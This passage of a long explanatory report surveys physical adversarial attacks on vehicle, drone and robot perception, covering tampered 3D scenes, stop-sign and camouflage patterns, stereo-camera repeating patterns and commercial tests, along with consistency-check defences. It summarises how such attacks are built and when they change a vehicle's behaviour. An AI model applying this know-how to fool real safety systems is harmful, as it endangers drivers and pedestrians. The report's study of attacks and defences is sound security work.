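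The test of DEGauss may also not have been fair. Hull and colleagues report that neither defence had public code, so they wrote their own versions and checked them against published results. Their DefenseSplat matched or exceeded the original's effect, but their DEGauss was weaker than the original on six of nine measures of how well it disrupts editing. They argue that because their version is "no stronger than the original", the attack's success can't be due to a weakened defence. This reasoning is backwards, because a weaker version would make the attack look too successful. The original DEGauss might do better on the stop sign and the horse, though only if the owner had used it.

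### Checking a file before using it

A cryptographic signature is the easiest check. It would expose ComplicitSplat's changes to a scene that a trusted publisher had already signed, but not CLOAK's, because those are in the photographs before the scene file is created.

Watermarks look similar, but their purpose is to let a scene's owner prove where a copy came from, using a message hidden in the scene. Jeong and colleagues point out that a watermark can't prevent editing. The survey *Intellectual Property Protection for 3D Gaussian Splatting Assets* (2026) describes edited copies that evade provenance checks as a threat to owners, and *RDSplat* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a watermark designed to survive generative editing. This helps an owner pursue a thief, but a developer checking whether a scene is intact needs almost the opposite, because a mark that survives tampering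 will also appear in a tampered file.

If the publisher shares the source photographs, a developer can render the scene from the same camera positions and compare the images. This should expose ComplicitSplat, whose attacker alters the scene file but not the photographs. The comparison may miss a disguise if the photographs don't cover the angle at which it appears. It would also miss CLOAK, because the photographs are tampered with too and would match the tampered scene.

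Comparing renders with those of a trusted original avoids the first problem, because a computer can render both scenes from any angle. The number of angles needed depends on how narrow the disguise is. Suppose it appears only within $\delta$ degrees of one direction, and the developer checks $N$ random directions from the hemisphere above the object. Each check has a chance of $\cos\delta$ of missing the disguise, so the chance that all of them miss is

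$$P = (\cos\delta)^N$$

About 50 renders from random directions reduce the chance of missing a disguise to 5% if it is visible within 20 degrees of its centre. A disguise visible only within 5 degrees takes about 790. Qiao and colleagues measured rendering speeds of over 200 frames a second on ordinary scenes, so 790 renders would take only about four seconds per object and scene. Evenly spaced directions would need fewer renders.

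A developer who has the original could just use it, and comparing the files byte by byte is a simpler way to check an exact copy and catches every change. Comparing renders is useful when the copy is supposed to differ, for example because someone has compressed it or converted it to another format. The developer then has to decide how much difference is normal. ComplicitSplat's refitting changed even the views that were meant to look untouched, typically by 1% to 5% of the full brightness range, but a harmless conversion might do the same. Replacing a car with a patch of lawn should make a much larger difference.

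Often there is no original scene to compare with. *GS-Checker* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this situation. It renders the scene from many angles, runs an image-forgery detector on each render and uses the results as votes on whether each blob was altered. It then resolves doubtful blobs by checking whether they are more like the suspicious ones or the normal ones in properties such as size and rotation. On 11 edited scenes, the tool's F1 score for marking altered areas (a combination of precision and recall, from 0 to 1) was 0.95 for added objects, 0.90 for modified ones and 0.78 for removed ones. The paper shows one untouched scene on which the tool raised no false alarm, but one scene is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate.

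The vote could miss hidden content. GS-Checker initially treats a blob as altered only if the forgery detector flags it in most views, and just 80 of the 210 views in CLOAK's scene showed the road texture. Even if the detector caught all 80, they would make up 38% of the vote. The later refinement or a lower threshold might correct this, but Han and colleagues tested only edits visible from most directions.

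| Measure | What the developer needs | Evidence against angle-dependent tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check | A trusted publisher who signs files | Proposed only |
| Renders compared with source photographs | Untampered photographs from enough angles | Proposed only |
| Renders compared with a trusted original | The original scene | Proposed only |
| GS-Checker | The file alone | Tested only on ordinary edits |
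| DefenseSplat | Renders or photographs of the scene | Tested: restored 6.1% of lost detections |
| DEGauss | An owner who protected the scene before release | Tested: restored 2.5% of lost detections |

Another way to check a file without an original is to look for views that contradict each other. *GhostSplat* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that this check can fail when the tampering is consistent across views. Gao and colleagues tampered with a downloadable model that builds 3DGS scenes from a few photographs, so that a faint pattern in the photographs makes it add or delete an object in every view. They then tested a filter that takes the median of five views, which discards anything that appears in only one of them. The filter always removed a test object visible from a single view, but the consistent object survived in 98% of scenes, the same as without the filter.

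A disguise like ComplicitSplat's falls between these two cases. The car would look like grass in five neighbouring views from above but not from the street, so a check of this kind would have to compare views that are far apart. Real car paint also changes appearance with the viewing angle, so a strict check would flag shiny bonnets too. For content that looks the same from every angle, Gao and colleagues suggest trusted reference images as a defence that could still work, but they did not test it.

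## When does a perception error change what a vehicle or robot does?

A car may still stop in time when its detector misses an object in most frames, because engineers design the software that acts on the detector's output to tolerate missed detections. In one test, printed patterns hid stop signs from detectors with up to 71% success, yet the simulated car never ran a stop sign. After the researchers redesigned the patterns around the car's braking distance, it ran the sign in most trials. Errors that shift an object's perceived position can change the car's behavior in far fewer frames than errors that hide the object. Camera-guided drones and robot arms have fewer safeguards of this kind, and researchers have recorded crashes and failed tasks on real machines.

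### How long must a miss last?

A tracker starts to follow an object only after the detector has found it in several frames in a row, which filters out brief false detections. It drops the object only after a longer run of misses, and until then it keeps predicting where the object should be. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses thresholds of six frames to start and 60 to drop, for a camera that takes 30 frames a second. With those settings, the tracker would keep following a car for two seconds after the detector stopped finding it. Apollo's thresholds are lower, at four and six frames, according to *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023, a different team from the one that developed the FCA camouflage).

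Suppose a detector misses an object in 90% of frames, and each frame is an independent trial. The chance that it misses the object in ten given frames in a row is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

For 60 frames, the chance is about 0.2%. Even an attack that worked in 98% of frames would succeed in 60 frames in a row only about 30% of the time. Jia and colleagues concluded that an attack on the detector alone needs a success rate above 98%.

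But neighbouring frames are not independent. A thirtieth of a second later, the camera sees the same pattern in the same light from almost the same angle, so whatever caused one miss will probably cause the next. Let $m$ be the overall share of missed frames and $c$ the chance that a miss follows a miss. The chance of $n$ misses in a row is then

$$P = m\,c^{\,n-1}$$

The table keeps $m$ at 90% and compares independent frames with an invented case in which $c$ is 98%.

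| Event | Independent frames | Similar neighbouring frames |
|---|---|---|
| 10 misses in a row | 35% | 75% |
| 60 misses in a row | 0.2% | 27% |
| 6 detections in a row | 0.0001% | 4% |

Clustering makes long runs of misses much more likely, which helps the attacker. It also makes runs of detections more likely, and one such run is enough to start a track. An average miss rate is therefore of little use for predicting what the car will do unless the timing of the misses is also known.

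### Stop signs that fooled the detector but not the car

Wang and colleagues printed full-size stop signs with published adversarial patterns and filmed them from the road. They measured how often each detector missed the sign in nine distance bands, then made a simulated car miss signs at random at the same rates. The car had a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers, and drove at 25 to 35 miles an hour. None of the five combinations of pattern and detector made the car run a stop sign.

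The explanation lies mostly in the braking distance. A car travelling at speed $v$ that can slow down at a rate $a$ needs

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 30 miles an hour with firm braking of 6 m/s², that is about 15 metres. With one of the patterns, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, so the tracker had it in time.

The 71% was also a poor measure of the attack. It is an average over nine distance bands for YOLOv2, an old detector that never found even the ordinary sign beyond 20 metres, so the five farthest bands would count as successes whatever was on the sign. The ordinary sign scores 66% by the same method. YOLOv2 found the patterned sign slightly more often than the ordinary one between 10 and 20 metres.

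Wang and colleagues then optimised new patterns for the distances that matter for stopping, from where the detector can first find the sign to where the car must start braking. The table gives results only for speeds at which the car always stopped for an ordinary sign.

| Detector and pattern | Missed, all distances | Missed, distances that matter | Ran the sign at 25 mph | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
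|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% | – | – |
| YOLOv2, redesigned | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% | – | – |
| YOLOv3, original | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% | 0% | – |
| YOLOv3, redesigned | 70.4% | 65.6% | 40% | 100% | – |
| YOLOv5, original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| YOLOv5, redesigned | 62.3% | 57.4% | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The redesigned YOLOv5 pattern has a lower overall score than the original YOLOv2 pattern, but it made the car run every sign at 35 miles an hour. So a detector score can understate the danger as well as overstate it.

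The results with zero violations also depend on the car's tracking thresholds and braking. In a further test at 35 miles an hour, the team varied both. With firm braking, which stops the car in 20 metres, the original YOLOv5 pattern still caused no violations. With gentle braking of 3.4 m/s², which takes 36 metres, the car ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's thresholds and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving platform. The simulation also treated every frame as an independent trial. Real misses tend to cluster in consecutive frames, so it may have underestimated how often a tracker loses the sign.

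Attacks on pedestrian detection changed the vehicle's behavior more often than attacks on sign detection. An older adversarial T-shirt led to collisions in an average of 47% of simulated runs, and a redesigned one in 82%. The 47% average falls to 33% when YOLOv2 is excluded. The comparison doesn't include a collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes.

### Why a misplaced box can matter more than a missing one

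A tracker estimates an object's velocity from the movement of its box, and uses that velocity to predict where the next box should be. If the detector puts the box slightly to one side for a frame or two, the tracker estimates that the object is moving sideways. By the time the detector recovers, the true box may no longer overlap the predicted one. The tracker then treats the true box as a new object and takes six frames to give it a track. Meanwhile, the false track can keep drifting for up to 60 frames.

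The memory that protects a car from missed detections also prolongs this error. Jia and colleagues tested the idea with digital patches on 20 recorded street clips. Shifting the bounding box in three consecutive frames redirected the track nearly every time, while attacks that only erased the box succeeded at most 25% of the time. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) applied the same principle to LiDAR, using physical objects to disturb a vehicle's bounding box and mislead the prediction module.

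The camouflage that Ju and colleagues presented in May 2026 is a fixed pattern painted on a vehicle. As an autonomous car drives past, its viewing angle changes steadily, and the pattern is designed so that this change shifts the detected box farther in each frame. In their main tests, the box was off by an average of 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 metres in three successive frames. If those frames are half a second apart, the error grows by 0.4 metres in one second, and a forecast that continues this motion for three more seconds adds another 1.2 metres. That can be enough for the forecast to place a car from the next lane in the autonomous car's path.

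The team digitally added the pattern to 220 scenarios from nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives. They fed the output of three camera-based detectors into two pipelines, each with its own tracker, prediction module and planner. An attack counted as successful if the planner braked at 3 m/s² or more within the three frames.

The headline success rate of 87.5% represents seven successes in eight scenarios with a van ahead on the right. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to nearly 100%. Those eight are among 100 scenarios in which the team tested patterns on the same recordings it had used to optimise them. The attack succeeded in 75 of the 100.

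The other 120 scenarios provide better evidence, because there the team tested each pattern on recordings it had not been optimised for. The average success rate was 55.3% with one pipeline and 62.2% with the other, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on one particular planner. The effect does depend on the detector. The patterns moved the box by up to 0.68 metres on the detector they were designed for, but by no more than 0.13 metres on any other.

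The main results don't include a car with a random pattern. The closest comparison is a version optimised without the objective that pushes the bounding box in the chosen direction. It still caused hard braking in 16% to 23% of cases, so some of the braking may come from unstable detections of an odd-looking car. The threshold for "hard" braking is also fairly low, since Wang and colleagues treat 3.4 m/s² as ordinary safe braking.

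A bigger limitation is that the recordings don't change when the car reacts. A real car that brakes passes the painted vehicle more slowly and at different viewing angles than the pattern was designed for. The illusion might fade after a brief jolt or last longer, and a replay cannot show which.

### Tests in which the car can react

In a closed-loop test, the car's actions determine what its sensors record next. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the stop-sign result as a reason to run such tests on real hardware, but most still use simulators.

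Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked three complete driving systems in the CARLA simulator with printed patches meant to make the car stop or leave its lane. They had full access to the model that processes the camera images, but not to the rest of the system. Patches that stopped the car often worked on several systems. Steering was harder to control, because a wrong path from the model still had to pass through other modules. Two of the systems steer towards the next GPS point on the route if its direction differs too much from that of the model's planned path. A simple rule like this can cancel an attack that has completely fooled the model, but it doesn't prevent an unnecessary stop, because a stationary car is still on its route.

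These were flat patches, and the three systems date from 2021 and 2022. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer system, SimLingo, which interprets the camera picture with a language model. Simulated pedestrians wore a pattern meant to look like a stop sign to the software. A single pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs, and neither did two who stood still. When two walked along with the car, keeping the pattern in view for longer, it stopped in five of ten runs.

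The controls weaken this result. Two walking pedestrians wearing the plain picture, without the hidden pattern, stopped the car in three of ten runs, and two in ordinary clothes stopped it in one of ten. Chance could easily explain the difference between the pattern's five stops and the plain picture's three. On the separate detector used for the optimisation, the pattern had worked 32.6% of the time and the plain picture 0.7%, but this clear advantage almost disappeared in the car's decisions. The experiment does support the importance of time in view, because neither the pattern nor the plain picture stopped the car when the pedestrians stood still.

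Some newer systems reason in words before they choose a path. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports closed-loop attacks that changed the planned path in 72% of cases for one such model, Alpamayo 1, and in 48% for its successor. This suggests that replacing the chain of modules with one large model doesn't stop attacks from changing the planned path, though the result is weak evidence about attacks that use 3D objects.

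### Drones that fly towards the error

A car that approaches a hidden obstacle usually gets a better view of it, which gives the detector another chance. With a drone that follows a person, the feedback can work the other way, because the drone flies closer whenever the target's box shrinks. The box's proper size is inversely proportional to distance, so if a pattern shrinks the box to a fraction $s$ of that size, the drone restores it by moving from distance $d$ to

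$$d' = s\,d$$

At $s = 0.5$, a drone following from 12 metres away moves in to 6 metres. The pattern then fills more of the picture, and some designs shrink the box further as the drone approaches.

Xie and colleagues printed such patterns on umbrellas and tested them on three commercial drones, with ten flights each. They had no access to the drones' software.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 metres | Came within 6 metres | Crashed |
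|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 metres | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 metres | Already within range | Already within range | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 metres | Already within range | Already within range | 8 of 10 |

Nine metres is close enough to capture the drone with a net gun, which the team also demonstrated. They suspect the two lighter drones lack the Mini 4 Pro's check on the tracker's state. If so, a fairly modest safeguard may prevent a crash, even though the drone still comes too close.

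Only one of the team's umbrellas fooled the commercial drones. The failure of the others limits the threat, but it also shows that a busy pattern alone isn't enough. In a separate test with full access to the tracking models, the best patterns brought the drone within half a metre every time. However, an experimenter carried the drone forward until the box regained its original size, so the test left out momentum, wind and any safety function in the flight software. The commercial flights are therefore the stronger evidence, but flights like these are uncommon. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) describes physical validation in research on small drones as limited.

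### Robot arms that fail at their tasks

Vision-language-action models send movement commands straight to the robot's arm, with no separate tracker to smooth out an error in a single frame. Errors still matter more at some moments than at others. Chen and colleagues focused their optimisation on moments when the scene changes quickly, such as the start of a grasp, which play much the same role as the last metres before a car must brake. They altered the texture of the object the robot had to handle, whereas Yang and colleagues placed a patterned sphere nearby. The table shows the average share of tasks the robots completed.

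| Work | Model | Setting | Normal | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | OpenVLA | Simulator | 75.9% | 11.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | π0.5 | Simulator | 97.2% | 30.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | π0 | Real two-armed robot | 60.2% | 28.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | RDT | Real two-armed robot | 43.2% | 17.6% |

Chen and colleagues also 3D-printed altered objects and tested them with a real robot arm, which failed in about 67% of trials. They report failure rates with unaltered objects only for the simulator, so the size of the effect on the real arm is uncertain. The simulator tests included a good control. Random noise on the object raised π0.5's failure rate only from 2.8% to 7.4%, while the optimised texture raised it to 69.3%. Textures designed for OpenVLA also transferred to π0.5 to some extent, making it fail in 28% to 37% of trials, depending on the type of task.

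Clutter alone can confuse these robots, so the sphere's effect needs more careful interpretation. In the simulator, π0 completed 75.1% of tasks on a clean table, 36.4% with the sphere, and 35.4% with unrelated objects and changed lighting but no sphere. Yang and colleagues did not report results for a plain sphere, but spheres optimised only to make the arm's movements jerky lowered success by just 8 to 12 percentage points. Most of the drop to 36.4% is therefore probably due to the sphere's pattern rather than its presence.

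In all these tests, failure means the robot did not complete its task, so the failure rate doesn't distinguish between an arm that drops a bottle and one that swings into a person. Chen and colleagues came closest to measuring an attacker's control over the arm, with textures designed to steer the gripper towards a different target. The model's commands stayed close to the ones the researchers had chosen, but they report how often the original task failed, not how often the gripper reached the new target.

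## What happened when such patterns were tried on products in use?

Nearly all the systems in the experiments so far were open-source models or research software, apart from a few consumer drones. Some commercial products have proved harder to fool. The designer of one car wrap had announced that it worked against a roadside camera, but it did so only after the team covered the windows as well. Two of 30 attempts to hide traffic signs from production cars succeeded. Commercial stereo cameras did worse. A simple repeating pattern made one of them misjudge distances by up to 20 metres.

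### A Toyota and a roadside camera

In August 2026, at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas, a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a patterned vinyl wrap drove past a Flock plate-reading camera. The pattern came from Bill Swearingen, who designs anti-surveillance wraps. "We proved it was effective," he said afterwards, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern to confuse* (2026).

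Swearingen had trained a model to generate patterns, test them against detection software and adjust any that failed. He said that after about 31 million tests, its patterns could defeat all 11 open-source detectors he had tried. According to TechSpot, those detectors include software found in systems associated with Flock's cameras.

The security company Bitdefender wrote that the camera recorded the Toyota but its software logged nothing. It added that Swearingen had mentioned difficulty with the wheels. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was A Car* (2026) noted that this was a single test, and that Donut Media, the YouTube channel that presented the car, had not yet released its video.

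In September, Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras, If You Turn Your Car Into A Blindfold* gave a fuller account. Without the wrap, the camera's software was more than 90% confident that it was seeing a vehicle. With the bodywork wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. When the team covered the windows too, the camera didn't trigger.

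According to Carscoops, the camera recognises a car by its wheels and heat as well as its bodywork, and a printed pattern does not hide the heat. The version that worked covered the side windows, which makes the car more dangerous to drive, so few people could use it.

It is also unclear how much the pattern contributed to the final result. Carscoops does not describe a test with plain vinyl over the bodywork and windows, and a car without visible windows may confuse a detector whatever its colour.

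The success may also have been narrow. Swearingen says that the camera saves a photo only if its confidence is at least 75%. If so, a score of 74% would leave the same empty log as a score of zero. Emergency braking software with a lower threshold might still detect the car, so the result is weak evidence either way about whether the wrap would endanger the driver by hiding the car from other vehicles.

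People had no trouble noticing the Toyota, which Carscoops thought would be easy to pick out among a million cars. Looking distinctive could also harm the driver's privacy when the pattern fails, because Flock says its software can identify vehicles by their colour, decals and damage. Even if the wrap had an independent 80% chance of working at each camera, a driver who passed ten cameras would evade all of them only about 11% of the time.

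Swearingen's project keeps its strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train their software on them, according to Fast Company Middle East. This is a sensible precaution, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to test how well the patterns work. Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) made the same complaint about similar products for people: "Without serious testing, there is no reason to trust the technology."

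### Thirty attempts to hide a sign

Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot* reported that Keen Security Lab misled a Tesla's Autopilot in 2019 with stickers on the road. But Keen had privileged access to the car's Autopilot computer, which an ordinary attacker wouldn't have.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from major brands without such access. Some of these researchers had run the simulated stop-sign tests a year earlier. Each car reads traffic signs with a camera and shows them to the driver. The attacks were flat stickers, not 3D objects, but they faced the same difficulty of transferring to an unfamiliar commercial system.

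The team chose three published attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests. None had public code, so they rebuilt them. They optimised each attack against each of two open-source detectors, which gave six patterns for a stop sign and six for a speed-limit sign. They drove each car towards the signs it could read, three times per pattern, on the roof of an empty car park. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

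| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Stop sign, car 1 | Stop sign, car 2 | Speed limit, cars 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 2 patterns | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 tests |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked (6.7%), while the average transfer rate in the original papers was 51.6%. FTE failed every time, although it had the best published record and had reportedly fooled an unnamed commercial car.

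Both successful patterns hid the stop sign from car 2 in all three runs. Wang and colleagues call this "highly reliable", but a pattern that worked half the time would also succeed in all three runs one time in eight. The result still shows that a published attack can hide a stop sign from a car sold to the public, even if the attacker knows nothing about the car's software. The team informed the manufacturers.

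The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it includes all the cars sold by five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four.

### Cars that remember a sign

To find out why the attacks mostly failed, Wang and colleagues placed an ordinary sign in view of each stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and dropped it only after passing its position. Ordinary tracking software usually drops a hidden object within about three seconds.

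With this kind of memory, a hiding attack has to work the whole time the sign is readable, because one clear detection is enough to store it. A fake sign has to fool the car only once. Suppose there are $m$ moments at which the car could store a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability $x$, independently of the others. The chances of success are then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1-(1-x)^m$$

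With $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and a fake sign 97%.

The team then reprinted the attacks, tested them on research models at distances of up to 30 metres, and applied a version of this formula to the results. The table compares the usual average over all distances with the estimate for a car that keeps detected signs in memory.

| Hiding attack | White-box, average | White-box, with memory | Transfer, average | Transfer, with memory |
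|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2's white-box rate fell so far largely because the attack worked in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres from the sign. The formula counts a detection at that range as a failed attack, but it may come too late for an automated car to stop, since firm braking from 25 miles an hour takes about 10 metres. The formula also treats the moments as independent. If failures cluster, as missed frames tend to, hiding an object is easier than these estimates suggest, and faking one is harder.

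Differences between the cars' detectors must help explain the failures on real cars, because memory alone can't. All six patterns failed on Car 1, even though it was the only one that did not keep signs in memory. Car 2, the one that two patterns fooled, did keep them. The manufacturers don't publish how their detectors work.

The team drove at 5 miles an hour for safety, which may also have made the attacks less likely to succeed against cars that keep detected signs in memory. At that speed, a sign readable from 40 metres stays in view for about 18 seconds, compared with 3 seconds at 30 miles an hour. If an attack hid the sign during 90% of one-second intervals, the formula would give it a 15% chance of success at 5 miles an hour and a 73% chance at 30. The same patterns might therefore work more often in normal traffic, although the camera would also have less time to read an ordinary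 sign.

Memory makes fake signs a greater concern than hidden ones. One version of SIB makes a detector report a stop sign where there is none. By the team's formula, it would succeed in 64.2% of transfer cases, compared with 12.4% for the hiding version. The researchers did not test fake signs on the four cars, so the 64.2% figure is an estimate from research models.

### Plain patterns that confuse stereo cameras

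A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and works out distance from the small shift between their images. If the lenses are a distance $B$ apart, the focal length is $f$ (in pixels) and an object's position differs by $d$ pixels, the object's distance is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

For a camera with $fB = 100$, a car 20 metres away has a shift of 5 pixels. If the software measures two pixels too few, the car seems to be 33 metres away, which is 13 metres too far. If it measures two pixels too many, the car seems to be 14 metres away, which is 6 metres too close.

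To measure the shift, the software must find the same spot in both images. On a surface with a repeating pattern, many spots look alike, so the software may match a spot with the wrong copy. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker can use simple repeating patterns to control the error quite finely, without any machine learning. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated.

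The tests covered two popular commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435, as well as two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo images with LiDAR. With the ZED2, an attacker could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or up to 12 metres closer. These are the largest errors, so typical ones may be much smaller.

In the driving test described in the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The autonomous vehicle's perception system then underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle. Half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. In the CARLA simulator, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 kilometres an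 hour.

At 30 frames a second, half a second is about 15 frames, whereas the tracker that Jia and colleagues described keeps following a lost object for 60 frames. An attacker can therefore make a car brake with a much shorter error than it would take to make the car forget an obstacle. It would be more dangerous if a car braked too late because an obstacle seemed farther away than it was, but the driving test produced only unnecessary braking. The test also took place at a controlled facility, with commercial cameras on a research vehicle rather than a commercial car.

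*DoubleStar* (2021) had already fooled stereo cameras with light, using strong beams to create false obstacles close to the camera. An earlier result on printed patterns seems to conflict with the new one. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a plain repeating pattern on a small patch barely changed the software's distance estimate, which was 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. That team needed an optimised pattern to fool a stereo network, and it also worked on an Intel RealSense camera. The results may differ only because the teams chose different repeating patterns. Testing both patterns on the same camera would show whether plain repetition is as dangerous as the newer study suggests.

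If ambiguous matches are the cause, the weakness should be widespread, because they are a problem for stereo vision in general. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) found that patches with individually optimised pixels transferred poorly between stereo networks. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found the same weakness in every type of system they tried.

The defences the team tested did not stop the attack, so they propose their own, based on similarity scores. Stereo software scores each possible match by how alike the two spots look. On an ordinary surface, one match usually scores clearly higher than the rest, while a repeating pattern produces several matches with nearly equal scores. The new method uses the scores to detect repeating patterns and suppress the false distances they cause. For traditional algorithms, the team changed the software to stop it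 from choosing a wrong match. For neural networks, they modified the models to respond differently to repeating patterns. It is less clear whether the method would detect an optimised pattern like the one in *DepthVanish*, which may not produce such close scores.

This defence could be worth having even if nobody attacks a stereo camera. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, told the University of Florida that these errors "can also happen naturally", for example when a camera faces a striped fence. A defence that also corrects everyday errors may avoid the loss of accuracy that Raff and colleagues count against hardening in their calculation.

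### Malicious use on the road

The tests in Las Vegas, on the car-park roof and in Florida were all demonstrations, so they don't show whether anyone has used such a pattern to cause harm. In 2019, an official quoted in Biometric Update's *Novel techniques that can trick object detection systems sounds familiar alarm* thought it "very likely" that a terrorist group or rogue state would exploit such a technique. The man in Denver traps taxis deliberately, but he uses ordinary traffic cones.

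A reliable count would require searching crash reports, incident databases and news archives, and even a thorough search could miss cases, because an attack is recorded only if someone recognises and reports it. When a hiding attack succeeds, the detector's log may contain nothing unusual, as with the Toyota. When a pattern causes needless braking, the event may look like an ordinary false alarm, especially if a fence could have caused it too. To distinguish an attack from an ordinary false alarm, an investigator would need the raw sensor recordings and preferably the object itself, so that they could test whether the same software still makes the error without the pattern.

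## Can a vehicle notice that it is being misled?

A vehicle has only a second or two to notice that it is being misled. The most common proposal is a consistency check, which raises an alarm when estimates that should agree do not. Published checks have caught more than 99% of some attacks. Nearly all of those attacks used flat patches or digital noise, not camouflaged cars or objects with optimised shapes, and some checks did much worse once the attacker knew about them. False alarms are another serious obstacle, because a check that wrongly flags one camera frame in a hundred could interrupt a drive hundreds of times an hour.

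### Two models, one picture

A car can run several models on the same camera picture. An object detector draws boxes, while an instance segmentation model marks the exact pixels that belong to each object. Noise that fools one may affect the other differently, so Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare their outputs. (This is a different Chen from the one whose team altered textures to mislead robot arms.)

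Their method pairs a box with a mask if the two have the same label and overlap enough, for example with an IoU above 0.5. If the detector reports $N_d$ objects, the segmentation model reports $N_s$, and they form $M$ pairs, the consistency score works out as

$$C = \frac{2M}{N_d+N_s}$$

With ten boxes, eight masks and six pairs, the score is 0.67. The check raises an alarm when the score falls below a chosen threshold.

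The team tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 street pictures from BDD100K, a public driving dataset, using digital noise that changed colour values by up to 6% of their range. They mainly measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random attacked picture gets a lower consistency score than a random clean one. It exceeded 85% for every pair and reached 99.9% for the best. Surprisingly, the best pairs were of similar models. Noise designed for one also fooled the other, but the two then detected different sets of non-existent objects.

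This result depends on noise that disrupts the whole scene. Suppose instead that both models report the same ten objects, and a pattern then hides one car from the detector. The score falls from 1 to 18/19 (about 0.95), which is still above the 0.91 that one pair of models averaged on clean pictures. Comparing the models' reports object by object would catch this case, but no comparison would help if the pattern hid the car from both models.

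Chen and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew about the check and had full access to both models. This attacker made the models' errors agree, which reduced the AUC to 95%. At that level, if one clean and one attacked picture were chosen at random, the clean one would look more suspicious about one time in twenty.

In a single physical test, the team drove towards a printed stop sign with an adversarial pattern. The detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found it, and the check raised an alarm in real time. The check handles about 20 frames a second on the team's hardware. However, the pattern targeted only the detector, and the software logged the alarm without passing it to the driving system.

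### Several cameras and successive frames

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that compares pictures from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments. A small neural network labels each sample as normal or as one of three attacks: blur from sound waves that disturb the camera's stabiliser, coloured strips from electromagnetic interference, or digital noise that creates ghost objects.

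In the CARLA simulator, the network labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 normal ones. Each decision took 0.16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor. But the training data contained the same three attacks, so the perfect score doesn't show that the network would notice a new one. An existing detector scored 98.1% on the same test, which suggests that these distortions are fairly easy to spot. Sahu and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the check.

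A camouflaged car would probably pass this kind of comparison. The paint is physically there, so it appears in overlapping cameras and in successive frames, and the pictures agree even though the detector is wrong. The defence for stereo cameras avoids this problem because it looks for ambiguous matches rather than disagreement. To catch a physical object, a check usually has to compare the outputs that different parts of the system produce from the pictures.

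### Does it move like a person?

A pattern can make a detector label the car ahead as a person, but the object still moves like a car, perhaps at 40 miles an hour. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, introduced a check based on this mismatch in 2023, called PercepGuard. It records the position, width and height of an object's box in each frame and feeds the sequence to a neural network trained on how boxes of each class usually change. The network predicts the object's class from this sequence alone, and PercepGuard raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the detector's label. Five frames are enough, or about a sixth of a second at 30 frames a second.

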